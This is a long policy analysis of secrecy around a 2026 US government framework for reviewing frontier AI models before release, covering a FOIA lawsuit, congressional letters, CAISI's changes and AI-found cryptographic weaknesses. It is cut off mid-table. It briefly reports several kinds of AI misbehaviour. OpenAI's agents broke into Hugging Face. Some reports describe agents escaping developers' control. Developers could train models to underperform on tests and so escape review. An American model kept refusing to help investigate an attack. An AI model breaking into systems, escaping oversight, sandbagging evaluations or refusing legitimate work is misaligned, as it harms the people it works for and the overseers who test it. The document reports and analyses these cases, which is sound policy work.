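The leaks do not make clear whose "employees" are meant. Nolan takes the word to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the government had won a limit on the internal use of unreleased models, which state laws do not regulate beyond requiring reports. But the word might equally mean federal employees, because the order had asked for rules on insider risk at the places where the government keeps a model. These are very different policies, and publishing one sentence of the text would show which one the United States has adopted.

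The leaks also don't show whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer affects the American public too, because UK AISI had become its main official source of published tests on American models. If the framework delays or blocks British access, fewer of those tests will be published.

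### Nobody can check the government's competence

The most basic complaint about the secrecy is that outsiders cannot check how good the review is. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and said the country could not run its most important technology on "secret, voluntary rules".

There were reasons to doubt the reviewers. The Brennan Center noted in June that CISA, one of the three agencies in charge, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA had escaped deep cuts but had been through a political purge of its leadership, and the Treasury knew about threats to banks but had little wider expertise in AI. None of this proves that the reviews were bad. The Fable episode is more direct evidence, because Anthropic specifically claimed that older models could do everything in the Amazon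 report that its model could. The government either had stronger evidence that it never released or acted on a weak finding. The public can't tell which, and neither can a bank deciding whether to rely on a model that officials might switch off.

This complaint is well supported, but publishing the framework would only partly address it. A framework describes how reviewers should conduct a review. To judge whether the reviewers are competent, outsiders would also need to see some of their findings, and CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on American models.

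### Secret rules favor the companies that know them

The Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* granted that the White House meant well but complained that a few large companies would know the standards while their competitors guessed. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that smaller and open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, and reported a similar complaint from the coalition asking for publication. Before the August meeting, Semafor wrote that a company that had not been briefed might have to decide whether to opt in to rules it had never read.

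Part of this complaint is weaker than it sounds. Most small developers make models that the framework will never cover, and open-model companies avoid the review entirely. The companies that lost sales in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, are two of the largest in the field. Forlini also reports that smaller companies attended the meeting, which seems inconsistent with the claim that officials shut them out, unless those companies heard less than the others.

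Harm is more plausible in two other ways. A company about to build its first frontier model has to plan its training, security and launch date without knowing what will trigger a review, while three established rivals have read the rules and helped to revise them. Customers may also come to treat a government review as an endorsement. Nolan found that open-model companies worried about this because they did not know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. So far nobody has identified a company that lost business or abandoned a model for these reasons, so the harm is still a prediction, though a reasonable one about a process that was only weeks old.

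Giving trusted partners early access creates a similar problem among customers. A security firm with early access to a model like Mythos 5 can find flaws that its competitors can't. Without published criteria, a firm that misses out cannot learn whether it failed a security check or lacked the right contacts.

### A voluntary scheme can act as a licensing law

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. It says the export order, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. People who agree on little else have reached the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The Foundation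 for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on June 26 that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

The description is literally accurate for Fable 5, since Lutnick imposed a license requirement by name. For GPT-5.6 it accurately describes the effect, because OpenAI delayed a general release until officials were satisfied. It is less certain that the framework itself works this way. Developers were still legally free to ignore it, and no company is known to have suffered for doing so. Just Security predicted in June that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme that lacked a statute, but Commerce withdrew its controls before that prediction was properly tested.

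Licensing and secrecy are separate issues. Congress could pass an open licensing law, and many critics would still object to it. But secrecy makes an informal license more dangerous because it hides favoritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or blocking a company whose competitor he has invested in. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. The concern has some basis, though, because by mid-June a federal judge had already found the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, as the Brennan Center noted.

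The same article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It proposes that Congress give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic took a similar position even on the night of the order, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The disagreement with the White House was therefore mostly about procedure.

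### Decisions about access leave open politics

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, applies the theory of securitization to these events. It accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but objects that a few officials and companies now decide, as a matter of national security, who may use a model, when and on what terms. It contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, which can also demand access to models, but under powers published in the AI Act.

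RUSI expects each company and each government to set its own tiers of access. It expects everyone outside the United States to be left waiting, and to turn to Chinese open models or try to build their own. It also expects companies that negotiate alone to find it hard to resist pressure from Washington, particularly if the Pentagon has just labelled them a risk.

The shutdown lends some support to the second of these predictions, because foreign users learned that one letter could cut them off overnight. Days later, European leaders met Trump and the heads of the AI companies at the G7 summit and, according to RUSI, did not discuss the order. But access was probably never a matter of open politics, since companies had been deciding it in private before officials took over part of the decision. RUSI itself traces staged releases back to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic alone had picked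 the first organizations to use Mythos Preview.

That change still ought to bring more openness, because citizens can expect a government, unlike a business, to explain its decisions. It brought a little, and ordinary politics resumed fairly quickly, though members of Congress had very little information to work with. Within five weeks of the order, they had sent their questions and put some of them to Kessler in public. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A Republican asked whether Congress should be scrutinizing the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

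### Five questions

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, offers the most useful test of the secrecy, and she accepts more of the government's case than most critics do. In Tech Policy Press on August 5, she conceded that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, as it is for other technologies with civilian and military uses. She then set out five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

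| De Mooy's question | What she thinks should be public | What the public knew by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The kinds of ability that count, the standard of evidence and how the NSA's director decides | Leaked terms, undefined |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum period, after which the developer may release the model | Up to 30 days; nothing on extensions or expiry |
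| Who decides who gets early access, and by what criteria? | Criteria for eligibility | The developer and the government choose together; no criteria |
| What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? | A written explanation and an appeal to another authority | No known procedure |
| What will the public be told, and when? | Yearly figures on reviews and outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction | No commitment to tell the public anything |

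Only the question about coverage relates closely to the classified benchmark, and De Mooy asks for the categories, not the tests. She also warns against publishing only a threshold of computing power, because developers can raise a model's abilities after the main training run with little extra computing power. The other four questions concern time limits, eligibility, appeals and reporting, which officials could explain without mentioning any hacking techniques.

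Her question about access shows how little information outsiders had. In August she put the number of approved organizations at roughly 100, five times Steptoe's figure for GPT-5.6. The list may have grown, or she may also have counted organizations approved for Anthropic's models. Outsiders can't reconcile the two numbers because officials published neither a list nor a total.

### What the defenders' reasons would justify hiding

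The White House never explained why it withheld the framework, so its defenders have had to supply the reasons.

One reason for secrecy is that developers can game a published test. A company that knows the questions can train its model to do badly on them without reducing its real abilities, and so escape review. This is a good reason to hide the test tasks but a weaker one to hide the threshold, because EO 14409 lets agencies share the threshold with developers, who are best placed to game it. Hiding the threshold from everyone else mainly keeps foreign governments from working out what the NSA can detect. The largest developers had already read the procedure, so withholding it from the public did not stop them from learning of any loopholes it contained.

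Another reason for secrecy is that details of a test can guide attackers. A transcript of a model breaking into a network is close to a set of instructions, and a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it. Officials can fairly keep both secret. They can also withhold a few parts of the procedure, since knowing where the government stores unreleased models would help a thief, and knowing which organizations hold Mythos 5 might too. This reason does not apply to the criteria for choosing those organizations, because knowing that a partner must, say, operate a power grid would not help an attacker.

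Reed Albergotti, a columnist at Semafor, offered a different defense. He agreed that secrecy did not inspire confidence, and that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. But he doubted that the government was hiding much, saying "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compared AI to the airplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and scientific progress, and thought it unrealistic to expect officials to certify a model as safe.

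He was probably right that the process was immature. The Foundation for American Innovation had made a similar criticism in June, when it accused the administration of not knowing its own standards. But immaturity is usually a reason to publish a draft and ask for comments, as NIST did that same week with its own method for designing AI tests. The claim of immaturity is also hard to reconcile with the White House's statement that the framework was complete, or with officials' earlier decisions to hold back two companies' models. Aviation is a poor example for defending secrecy, because engineers and airlines could learn from crashes only if somebody told them what had gone wrong.

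Albergotti's other point is stronger. He thought the reviews were really meant to give the US government a head start in cyber defense and attack, which it would want to keep private. That would justify keeping secret what the NSA learns from a model, at least until others can use the model. It would also confirm the critics' suspicion that the reviews serve military ends as well as public safety, and give the public more reason to want to know how long the government may keep a model to itself.

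## August to December 2026: courts, Congress and outside groups ask to see the rules

In August 2026, the White House gave no reason for withholding its framework for reviewing AI models. By the end of October, a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) had forced officials to give several reasons, which are the best evidence so far of why they kept the framework secret. Members of Congress and advocacy groups also requested the framework or the policy behind it, but they did so by letter, and officials can ignore a letter more easily than a court.

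### A request for the unclassified part

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, made its FOIA request on August 7, four days after an official remarked that the White House did not have to publicize the framework just because it was unclassified. The request went to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export control bureau and two White House offices that count as agencies under FOIA: the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Protect Democracy did not sue the NSA, which could have invoked its own secrecy statute.

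Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the scheme. It also requested similar records on Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not request the classified benchmark or threshold and, according to its *Complaint* (2026), sought only "the unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". The case is therefore a good test of whether officials will disclose how they review models if they can keep the tests themselves secret.

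In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) wrote for the group that frontier models should undergo rigorous testing, and the group did not object to the reviews. But he argued that this administration had a record of playing companies off against one another and had already retaliated against an AI developer, so the public should not have to assume it was acting in good faith.

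Protect Democracy asked the agencies to expedite its request, and FOIA requires them to decide within ten days whether to do so. The cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The office did have a backlog, which it reported as 144 requests for the third quarter of the fiscal year, but it was catching up quickly, having processed 110 requests that quarter and received only 13 (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). Commerce and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline. The science office asked the group to resubmit its request by another route, so the time limit began again on August 25.

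The group sued on September 1. It asked the court to order a search for the records by September 15 and their release by September 30, along with a Vaughn index describing anything withheld. It argued that waiting would make the records useless, because officials apply the framework to each new model and developers release a new model every few weeks or months. Congress also had until September 30 to decide whether to extend legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. Gold Eagle depended on those protections, and a senior official had admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them.

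The complaint also contrasts the government's silence with the disclosures that followed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on why its safeguards had failed. The same day, the evaluator METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research published their own reconstruction, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Protect Democracy pointed out that people trying to prevent a repeat could not tell whether the government's review even tested for such behavior. The contrast is fair, because an account of how hundreds of agents attacked a company is probably more useful to an attacker than a description of who reviews a model and for how long.

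### What the agencies produced

The science office released the first records, totaling 132 pages, within two weeks of the suit. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly everything of interest was blacked out. The records did show that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. This was unsurprising, since Trump's order had named Kratsios's office among those to consult.

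On September 15, the two sides filed a joint report with the court in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework;
- records given to AI companies that disclosed the terms for taking part in Gold Eagle;
- documents identifying the "trusted partners";
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle.

The group narrowed its request in the hope of getting the most important documents sooner. The cyber director's office answered for all four agencies on October 30, 84 days after the original request. That was quick by FOIA standards. A simple request to the Education Department took an average of 171 days in 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The office found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. The refusal came despite an agreement struck with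 the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The letter came with a Vaughn index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of it.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed | Reasons these imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3, 5 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; privileged internal communications |
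| Draft of the executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; companies' confidential customer lists |

The public learned more from this refusal than from the 132 released pages, because it revealed the framework's title, date and length. Seven pages is short for a document that was supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and the choice of partners. That gives some support to the Semafor columnist's suspicion that the government did not yet have much to hide.

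The index listed no terms of participation in Gold Eagle, although the White House had announced in July that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports of software flaws. Either the companies joined without written terms, or the search missed the terms.

### What the exemptions imply

Officials cited exemption 1, which covers classified information, even though one of them had referred to the framework in August as unclassified. That official may have been careless. Someone may have classified the framework after the request arrived, which is legal under certain conditions. Or only a few passages may be classified, such as a reference to the NSA's threshold, in which case officials should have released the rest.

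The cyber director's office said it could not separate out any part of the framework for release. That is hard to accept, because the office itself disclosed the title, and people briefed by officials had already described the main points to Axios. Officials had also gone through the framework with companies on August 4. If it was classified by then, everyone who saw it should have needed a security clearance.

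The government should be able to settle these doubts by telling the court who classified the framework and when, because Exemption 1 depends on Executive Order 13526. The order sets the standards for classification and leaves the decision to officials with authority from the president, as the Department of Justice explains in its guide to the act. A date before August 3 would suggest that security was a reason from the start, while one after August 7 would suggest that officials looked for a stronger legal ground once somebody had asked for the document.

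For exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat warnings and defensive measures that companies share with officials. The act might cover a software flaw that a developer reported to Gold Eagle, but it is a poor fit for a procedure that the government wrote itself or a list of a developer's customers. Citing it suggests that the administration regards the whole scheme as cyber defense, though the framework also determines who may use a commercial product.

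Under Exemption 5, the one most concerned with internal deliberation, the government cited the privileges for presidential communications, deliberation before a decision and lawyers' advice. These privileges plainly fit the draft order, and almost any administration would withhold a draft like it. Officials wrote it nine days before Trump signed the final version, and according to Bot Mutiny it included discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about who had authority to do what.

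But the government also offered that draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, so the search produced no finished document explaining what law allows the scheme. The missing explanation matters more than the draft, because Just Security had noted in June that Trump cited no statute. A company deciding whether it can safely refuse a review has no official account of the law to consult.

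The argument for applying the exemption to the framework is much weaker. The White House had called the framework complete, which undercuts the claim that it is privileged as deliberation. The presidential privilege protects confidential advice to the president, but officials had presented this document to the companies it would affect. If a court accepts the presidential privilege anyway, a president could keep almost any voluntary scheme secret by having White House staff write it.

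The use of Exemption 4 suggests commercial secrecy. The government said it withheld the 28 messages because the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. Developers would keep such lists secret even if no security agency were involved. But no company supplied the government's choice of partners, although publishing that choice would reveal some of the customers. Security is also a plausible reason to withhold the names, since a thief who wanted access to a restricted model could use them to pick targets.

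The first of these messages is dated June 25, the day Axios reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next release, so officials were clearing customers more than a month before they finished the framework. The last is dated September 17, well after OpenAI and Anthropic had put the disputed models on general sale. For nearly three months, then, the government was telling developers which organizations it had cleared, although a White House official said in July that no permission for releases was "required or granted". The official's statement may still be true in law.

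Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. In a FOIA case, the government has to justify each exemption, and the judge may read the disputed records in private, which would be quick here because there are only seven pages. Judges usually defer to officials on whether a disclosure would harm national security, so the classification claim may succeed even though it came late. They defer less on whether a policy was final.

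### What legislators asked

Congress knew little more than the public. Protect Democracy alleged in its suit that legislators had not seen the rules either. A committee could have demanded the rules, but the majority party controls the committees and their subpoenas. Most of the legislators who wrote letters in the summer and autumn of 2026 were Democrats, who were in the minority in both chambers.

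Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, wrote to six senior officials on August 3, the day the White House said the framework was finished. They called the administration's approach to AI models "ad hoc and unpredictable" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns when they ordered Anthropic's models off the market in June and had OpenAI limit its release. But they objected that developers, customers and allies could not plan around rules they had never seen.

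The senators based much of their case on competition with China. They wrote that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown. They also noted that the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because the leading American one kept refusing to help. The share price is weak evidence, since many things move a stock. The refusals better support the senators' worry that American developers, unsure what officials want, will make their models too cautious to use.

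The senators' nine questions covered the standard for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so and the means of appeal. In two other questions that bear closely on public knowledge, they asked whether independent experts could help design the classified benchmark and how officials recorded the changes they pressed developers to make to their models, including informal requests backed by a threat of export controls. FOIA gives the public access only to records, so it can't reveal a request that an official made by telephone and never wrote down.

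The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". This is a standard way to separate public from secret information. The administration could have published its framework in the same form, which the Biden administration had used for its AI memorandum in 2024.

Republicans were also uneasy, but mainly about what the government did not know. In a letter of August 5, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana urged the Treasury to consider ways of seeing more of companies' unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). He was reacting to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which no one traced to OpenAI's model for several days. Giving the Treasury more visibility would not by itself tell the public anything. The main Republican appeal for openness about test results was still Senator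 Ted Budd's request in June that CAISI resume publishing.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the administration most directly to explain CAISI's silence. In a letter of August 13, Khanna (2026) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify, by September 1, the departures of two directors in four months, the removal of the web page on testing agreements, and the block on the center's reports.

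Khanna's main concern was that the center's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the AI Action Plan had told it to study. He quoted the assessment of Kimi K3 that it had published with Britain's institute in July, so he was not accusing it of publishing nothing.

This omission is hard to explain if officials stopped publishing only to keep information from attackers. The center kept publishing reports on Chinese models' ability to break into networks, which might help a hacker, but left out findings on whether the models repeat party slogans, which would not. Its small staff, which had no permanent director, may not have had time for propaganda tests, but no official gave that explanation.

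Another member of Congress, Zoe Lofgren, was still demanding on October 19 that Lutnick and the energy secretary comply with earlier requests, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026).

### The left-right coalition and the bills before Congress

Twenty-eight organizations with widely different interests wrote to Trump on September 9 to ask for the framework's release. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that Americans for Responsible Innovation led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The other signers included free-market groups such as the R Street Institute, consumer and housing organizations, opponents of surveillance and an association of voice actors.

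Some of these groups want much stricter regulation of AI and others want very little. They could agree on publication because it would let one side see how weak the scheme was and the other see how intrusive it was. They also avoided challenging the president's aims, telling him that more public debate would help the country keep its lead over China.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies sent copies of the letter to the leaders of both parties in the House and the Senate. They argued that policymakers needed "full access" to the framework while writing their own rules for frontier AI. This was their most practical argument, because a legislator who wants to replace the framework or make it permanent has to know how long reviews last and what officials do with the results. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News reported on it the next day, and its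 answer in the FOIA case seven weeks later suggests that the letter did not change its position.

The bills under discussion would have given the public more information about developers than about officials. The disclosure rules in the draft Great American AI Act apply to companies, as do the California rules on which Trahan and Obernolte modeled them. The draft rules would not have required the government to explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous or who may use it first.

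The five senators had asked for a different kind of law, one setting out "a public, durable, and technically grounded framework" for the government's own decisions. Congress had enacted neither kind by early December. The senators' kind would have settled much of the FOIA dispute, because officials can hardly claim that a procedure written into a statute is privileged advice.

### The Super Intelligence Force and a third name for CAISI

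In late September, after a series of reports about AI agents escaping their developers' control, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House and asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety accord. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on November 8, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. Like the framework, the accord depended on the companies' cooperation, and outsiders could not tell whether they were complying.

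On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* linked it to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump was expected to make his "AI czar". The director oversees the intelligence agencies and answers to the president, so putting him in charge of AI would strengthen the security agencies' role and the president's control.

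CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in about a year and a half. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean the center now studies only machines that surpass people.

A change in whom the staff answer to may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is still formally part of the Commerce Department. The officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current employees, did not publicly identify the office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center but said Trump had asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks.

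Critics worry that White House officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that nonpartisan experts would make such decisions. The reported ouster of Collin Burns and the halt on publishing give this worry some support.

Scientists at the center also lost a written protection they could have cited when objecting to a suppressed result. On August 19 the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy, which applies to all its agencies. According to a September 23 letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the department removed commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, and a provision for independent review of methods. In another letter, Senator Ron Wyden named NIST among the agencies whose data the public relies on (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026).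 Both letters are mainly about census and economic statistics, and neither alleges interference with AI tests.

Others told the Associated Press that being close to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center needed both, since the June order had passed it over and its budget of $10 million a year was still about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If the center can reach the president's staff, they may at least read its warnings.

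Britain's AI Security Institute answers to ministers and still publishes results on named models, which suggests that closeness to political leaders need not lead to secrecy. But its place in government is formal and public. An informal line to an unnamed White House office leaves outsiders with nobody to hold responsible if a report disappears. It may also make the center's work harder to obtain under FOIA, because advice that passes through the president's close aides is easier to withhold as a presidential communication.

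By November there was still no sign that the arrangement would bring the center a larger budget or a permanent director, and the center had not resumed publishing reports on American models. No evidence had emerged that anyone had altered a finding, but so few findings were public that outsiders would have had trouble noticing.

### Whether security or executive control explains the secrecy

Security and executive control are hard to separate here because the same few offices were responsible for both. Commercial confidentiality and security together explain reasonably well why officials would withhold the names of trusted partners, and ordinary legal caution explains why they withheld the draft order. But a wish to keep control of the process explains why they withheld the framework better than either of those explanations does.

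The timing is the main evidence for this. In August an official could easily have said that publishing the framework would endanger the country, but instead said that the White House did not have to share it. The government claimed damage to national security only when it had to answer in court. Government lawyers routinely cite every exemption that might apply, so a late claim may still be true. But officials had already discussed the document with companies, and they have not publicly explained why it would be dangerous for voters or legislators to see every part of it.

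Even if the motive was control, the national security framing made the secrecy easier to defend. If Trump had set up the same reviews to protect consumers, officials could still have withheld customer lists under exemption 4 and drafts under exemption 5. But they would have had no plausible claim to classify the framework and no cybersecurity statute to cite, so they would have had to rely on privilege alone to withhold a finished policy they had already presented to industry. Because the actual reviews concern hacking, officials could also ask a judge to defer to them on national security, where courts are least willing to overrule the government.

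## November and December 2026: the cryptography findings and ways to divide public from secret information

In late 2026, AI companies produced information with a much stronger case for secrecy than the White House's seven-page framework. In the space of a week, Anthropic published one set of cryptographic findings by an unreleased model in full, then joined OpenAI in announcing another set without naming the codes concerned. Comparing the two helps to show which information about unreleased models needs protection, and for how long.

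### The lattice papers

Lattice cryptography hides secrets in high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with the right key and very hard to navigate without it (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to protect data against future quantum computers. Most web browsers already support ML-KEM, according to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits.

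On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on the subject, with proofs that a computer can check. The most prominent result is a quantum attack on structured lattices, which both standards rely on. These lattices have a regular algebraic pattern that makes them efficient.

The formula for the attack's speed says little about its actual cost. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size n, the number of steps grows roughly as

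n^(c log n),

where c is a constant. With c set to 1, logarithms to base 2 and the standards' n of 256, this comes to 256^8 = 2^64 steps, which would be alarmingly few. But the formula leaves out factors that are enormous at this size. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 experts, used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate its cost. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what an attacker needs against the weakest versions of the two standards.

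Outsiders could establish this quickly because they had the papers. Anthropic had shown them to several CIRG members two weeks before publication, and Ryan published his own analysis the day after. On December 3, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The experts' advice differed slightly, and readers could compare their reasons. Ryan told organizations still planning to adopt the standards to watch for further guidance, while CIRG recommended going ahead and choosing the highest security level each application could support.

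Computer-checked proofs do not make such experts unnecessary. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), which discussed earlier findings, warned that such a proof depends heavily on the theorem's wording, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert.

After this disclosure, outsiders still could not run the model. A failed attack is good evidence that a code is secure only if people know how hard the attacker tried, and CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

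### Weaknesses in codes now in use

On December 2, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, codes meant to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting codes now in use.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

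Outsiders could check almost none of this. The best corroboration came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA. His confirmation adds some support, but it came from a close ally that could not show its evidence either.

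Others had to guess. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common type of code, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He thought RSA, an older type, might work as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and told people to assume the problem affected anything that used either type. Tsai quotes both men. A company that can't replace everything at once would set different priorities depending on whose advice it followed.

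The severity is also unclear. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That might mean they had a finished method that needs more computing power, or only a promising idea. If they had a practical attack, they could prove it without explaining how it works. An outsider would supply a public key, and the companies would return the matching private key. But they couldn't do this with a theoretical attack, and the test would reveal which code was weak.

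This vagueness did some harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes seemingly mixed messages that made it hard for even cybersecurity experts to judge the threat. The NSA wrote of a "significant threat" on the same day that it and two other government bodies said there was no immediate and widespread one. Bitcoin fell sharply, though investors were already nervous because of rumors that AI was close to solving a famous math problem with implications for encryption.

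The details of the cryptography findings have at least as strong a claim to secrecy as anything else officials or companies have withheld in this dispute. A working method would threaten systems that almost everyone uses, and nobody can repair them quickly. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, expected to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. Repairs also won't protect messages that an enemy has already copied, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. Even knowing the name of the code could help a rival with a capable model decide where to direct its computing power.

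Defenders can do much without knowing the method because the remedy already exists. The government and the companies told them what to move to and roughly how urgently. Officials have published less than that about how they review models. The companies, not government testers, found the weaknesses, but a warning from the NSA probably carried more weight than one from two businesses that sell AI would have.

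### Disclosing carefully and pausing research

The NSA reportedly also asked companies to stop looking for further weaknesses. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at its request, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story reprinted by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic paused in October. But VandeHei said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and Anthropic published its lattice papers in November, so any pause did not stop all publication.

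The agency was also considering stricter rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the NSA a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial users could do with models in this field. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Cryptographers who agreed to voluntary review in the 1980s could still publish over the NSA's objections.

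Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research, including "who sees what when". The security expert Christopher Soghoian thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. Another said that some foreign cryptographers risked having their own work classified and no longer being able to read it.

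Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, treats the disclosure of findings and the pace of research as separate questions, though the reported pause combines them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, welcomes coordination with security agencies and accepts that dangerous findings may need careful disclosure while people prepare a fix, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people come to trust codes that survive open attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

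A short pause is easier to defend than Goldwasser allows. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal this work, so it might be worthwhile to take a few weeks to tighten security before there are more results to steal. Over many months her argument is better, because companies that have stopped looking can't warn anyone about what they would have found. The public also loses more from a pause than from secrecy, because secret findings already exist and officials can release them later.

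### Criteria for withholding

Anthropic's decisions over the year suggest that whether to publish a result should depend on what a reader could do with it, and that a sensitive subject is not by itself a reason for secrecy. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from July, describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use. In November the company published an attack on standards that many systems do use, but nobody could carry out the attack. It withheld its findings only when they might help someone break codes in use.

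Three questions therefore apply to any piece of information: would publishing it help an attacker, could defenders act on it, and when would the reason for secrecy end?

| Information | Help to attackers | Use to defenders | When secrecy could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice attack | Little without a vast quantum computer | Choosing stronger settings and alternative codes | No secrecy needed |
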